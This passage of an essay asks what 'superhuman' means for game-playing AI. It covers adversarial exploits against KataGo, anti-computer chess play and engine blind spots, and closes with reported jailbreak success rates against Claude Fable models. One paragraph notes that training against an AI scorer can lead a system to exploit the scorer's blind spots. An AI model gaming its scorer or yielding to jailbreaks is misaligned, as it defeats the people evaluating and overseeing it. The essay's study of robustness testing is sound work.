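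Another defence of the label is that a machine found the exploit. One reader of the essay objected that people were merely carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had discovered with a substantial amount of computing. The essay's author compared this with preparing for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the author studied Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings and won with it, people would say that the author had beaten Carlsen. The reader replied that the author would have a much more doubtful claim to the win after querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

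The objection is right about discovery. Professionals and amateurs used KataGo for about three years without, as far as anyone knows, finding the ring attack, so a person without a machine's help would probably need a very long time to find it. The objection is less convincing about who won the games. A person can't memorise replies to every possible position, so Pelrine had to learn a general plan and adapt it to each opponent, including programs whose networks he couldn't query. Professional chess players also prepare with computers, and their wins still count as their own. The machine's role doesn't reduce the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use a machine too.

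The most interesting reply is that people also have weaknesses. If someone could freeze a copy of a world champion and play it a million times, they would probably find some way to win. Nobody can run that experiment, but the champion's weaknesses seem likely to differ in kind from KataGo's. The essay predicts that only another top grandmaster could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play that people could understand. KataGo, by contrast, loses to an opponent that novices beat, because it makes a mistake that amateurs easily avoid.

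People also learn from their losses. Pelrine used the same plan to beat a KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 even games on a public server. A professional who lost a large group that way would go over the game, find the simple defence, and probably not fall for it again, though a subtler trick might work several times.

Part of this difference comes from freezing the program. A human champion who forgot every game overnight would also keep losing to the same opening trap. A program that kept learning might not, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while adversaries are learning to exploit it, though they didn't test one. Canaan and Togelius (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no comparison of people and machines at a game is completely fair. That seems right, and it is a reason to report the conditions instead of arguing about whether they were fair. Most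 people use a Go program as a fixed system, and for that use its inability to learn from a loss is a weakness.

The people closest to the work have settled on narrower labels. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes Adam Gleave, who helped to develop the attacks, as saying that his team now calls such programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both are better than the unqualified word. For KataGo before the repairs of December 2022, the evidence supports some versions of the claim and refutes others:

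| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It beats professionals who play normally | Almost certainly true |
| A strong player is unlikely to find a repeatable win without a machine | Probably true |
| No human can beat it | False |
| It never loses through a mistake that an amateur would avoid | False |

### How chess programs outgrew anti-computer play

Chess players once had a repeatable way to trouble the best programs. Older chess programs looked a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the resulting position with a formula. They missed bad consequences that lay just beyond that limit, a problem called the horizon effect. In anti-computer play, the human therefore kept the position quiet and slowly built an advantage that would become decisive only beyond the program's search limit. Some players also chose unusual openings that weren't in the program's opening book, a stored collection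 of good early moves.

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In the rematch he tried unusual openings, which probably hurt him more than the machine. IBM's team adjusted Deep Blue between games, so Kasparov, like the poker professionals who played Libratus, did not face a fixed system. The match showed that Deep Blue could beat the world champion over six games, but not whether he would have learned to beat a single, unchanged version of it. IBM didn't give him another rematch.

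| Year | Human player | Program | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The three drawn matches show that Deep Blue's win had not ended the contest between people and computers. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik won the second and third games with conventional anti-computer play. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which is risky because computers defend such positions very well. The level score therefore does not show that he had exploited a weakness twice before he stopped playing that way.

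Four years later Kramnik lost clearly to Deep Fritz, and in one game he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. Almost any club player who took over at that moment would have prevented the mate, so the world champion, like KataGo, fails the definition of human robustness if it is read literally. But Deep Fritz had no way to make him repeat the mistake. An exploit has to be repeatable, and a definition that omits this requirement will count ordinary blunders as exploitable weaknesses.

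Anti-computer play seems to have stopped working against the best programs sometime between 2003 and 2006. Nobody can date it precisely, because the last major match between a human and a computer was in 2006. Since then, programs on ordinary computers and even phones have beaten the strongest players.

### Why Go was different

The old weakness in chess came mostly from limited search, so faster computers and better search methods reduced it in every kind of position. *Chess AI* (2021) uses Plaskett's Puzzle as an example, a composed position in which White has a forced checkmate. Stockfish 14, a leading chess engine, at first rated Black ahead by the equivalent of almost three pawns, but reversed its evaluation when it searched deeper. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate takes 30 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), and Stockfish found the key move only at a nominal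 depth of 37. The search took longer than expected because the engine searches unpromising lines less deeply.

KataGo's network misjudges certain groups, and more search is of limited help. Even a billion visits per move didn't correct the error in the five positions that Wang and colleagues tested. When KataGo starts to go wrong, the decisive capture may also be a hundred moves away, too far ahead for search to correct a confident mistake.

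The way programs learn may also matter. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to such weaknesses, and chess programmers could learn from decades of games against people who deliberately aimed for positions that computers misunderstood. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, since Leela Chess Zero also learned by playing itself and no one has published a comparable way for people to beat it. Perhaps chess offers fewer opportunities for such an error, or perhaps nobody has searched hard enough. KataGo had also gone for years without a known exploit before 2022, so the lack of a published one for chess engines is only moderately reassuring.

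Chess engines still have blind spots, most clearly in fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can't win but can stop the stronger side from making progress. Searching further ahead helps little in these positions because nothing changes. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored one position from the game at +7 in its own favour, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally corresponds to a chance of winning above 99%, but the game was a draw.

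*Diversifying AI* (2023) examines a set of blocked positions based on a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. Its comments suggest that Stockfish does better on positions with fewer variations to calculate, and worse on those where the solver has to recognise a pattern. So one position can be easy for the engine and another hard, even if they look alike to a person.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for errors without knowing the right answer. For example, an engine should give equivalent positions the same score. Leela Chess Zero sometimes broke such rules, though the researchers limited its search to 400 positions. An inconsistency proves at least one score is wrong, but it doesn't show a human opponent how to reach the position or win from it.

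A fortress is also worth less to a human player than a ring, which wins the game. A fortress can turn a loss into a draw, but only if the player manages to build it against an extremely strong opponent. For chess, it seems fair to say that there is no known, repeatable way to beat the top engines at full strength, and that the engines still misevaluate some positions that a good player understands.

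### When the worst case should decide

Average-case performance is the better guide when nobody gains from a failure. A professional who uses KataGo to review her own games will hardly ever see a large ring of stones, and she would lose more than she gained by switching to a weaker program to avoid the problem. The worst case matters more when somebody wants the system to fail. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, give automated trading and critical infrastructure as examples.

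How much weight the worst case deserves depends on how often such an opponent turns up and how much damage a failure does. The rock-paper-scissors program Phasenbott won an average of 232 points a match and lost 112 to its most damaging opponent, while Shofar won 152 and lost 17. Lanctot and colleagues subtract the worst loss from the average win, which gives the two equal weight and puts Shofar ahead by 135 to 121.

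A user could instead ask how common the damaging opponent is. If each program meets its own worst opponent in a share *q* of its matches, the two do equally well when

232(1 − *q*) − 112*q* = 152(1 − *q*) − 17*q*

which gives *q* = 80/175, or about 46%. Phasenbott is therefore the better choice unless nearly half its matches are against an opponent that has its measure.

The threshold is so high because Phasenbott loses less from a bad match than it gains from an ordinary one. For safeguards against serious misuse, the threshold can be much lower. If one failure does 10,000 times as much harm as one useful answer does good, one successful attack in 10,000 requests cancels all the benefit. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can also keep reusing it, so the failure rate among ordinary users is a poor measure of the risk.

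Sometimes the damaging opponent is another AI system. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers may use one AI system to score another's behaviour during training. Training rewards answers that the scorer overrates, so it can lead the system to find the scorer's blind spots even though nobody intends this. A scorer that judges nearly all ordinary answers correctly may therefore still be a poor one.

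### Rewriting two claims

A claim about a system that people have attacked should state the version, the testers, their access and effort, the failures they found and the date. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) comes close to this standard. It describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify each other's pieces. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a top player, and scored 85%, counting draws as half a win. The researchers chose a long series partly to give him a chance to find and exploit weaknesses, and they told him that Ataraxos would not adapt.

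If the games had been independent, a test of whether Ataraxos was more likely to win than lose would have given a *p*-value below 0.00026. (That figure fits a record of 15 wins, four draws and one loss.) But the researchers warn that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was adapting. Attendees at the Stratego world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. The evidence supports the claim that Ataraxos convincingly beat one top player while he was trying to learn its weaknesses, but 20 games are too few to say that nobody could learn to beat it. Anyone who copies the study design should list the results in order, so that readers can see whether the human was improving.

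The 2019 survey's statement that Go programs "achieve super-human level" could become, for KataGo:

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's strongest network of June 2022, using 4,096 visits a move, was much stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. They could query the network but not read its weights. They trained an adversary for 2,223 GPU-days, and it won 973 of 1,000 games in results published in 2023. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had studied the adversary's games, won 14 of 15 even games without computer help against a customised version of KataGo on a public server.

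This is longer, but readers learn from it that the program is extraordinarily good and that a prepared person can beat it. It also includes no claim about networks released since.

For a model's safeguards, the claim to rewrite is the one Anthropic reported from CAISI, that those on Claude Fable 5 were "extraordinarily strong". Using results from outside Anthropic, it could become:

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 through its ordinary API with 1,500 attacks prepared in advance and found no universal jailbreak. The attacks did not adapt to the model's answers. Amazon researchers had found a narrower jailbreak within three days of the model's release on June 9. A separate automated campaign produced 620 harmful answers, a success rate of 2.72%.

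The complete version would also list the safety classifier running in each test, because Anthropic installed a new one before the model returned on July 1.

The claim should include the percentage of attacks that succeeded, because a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted 1,315 failures for the older Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for the newer Fable 5.1, which makes the two models look about equally safe. But attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1. If the counts and rates cover the same attempts, Opus 4.8 faced about 22,800 and Fable 5.1 only about 15,700.

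The version number matters just as much. Attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and the success rate of the lowest-effort kind of attack rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Part of the overall increase came from Fable 5.1 refusing less. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5, and a model that answers more often has more chances to give a harmful answer. Counting only the prompts that each model answered narrowed the gap for the most thorough kind of attack from 3.7 percentage points to 2.4, but the gap for the lowest-effort kind persisted. A buyer who relied on Fable 5's results when choosing Fable 5.1 would have greatly underestimated how often attacks succeed.
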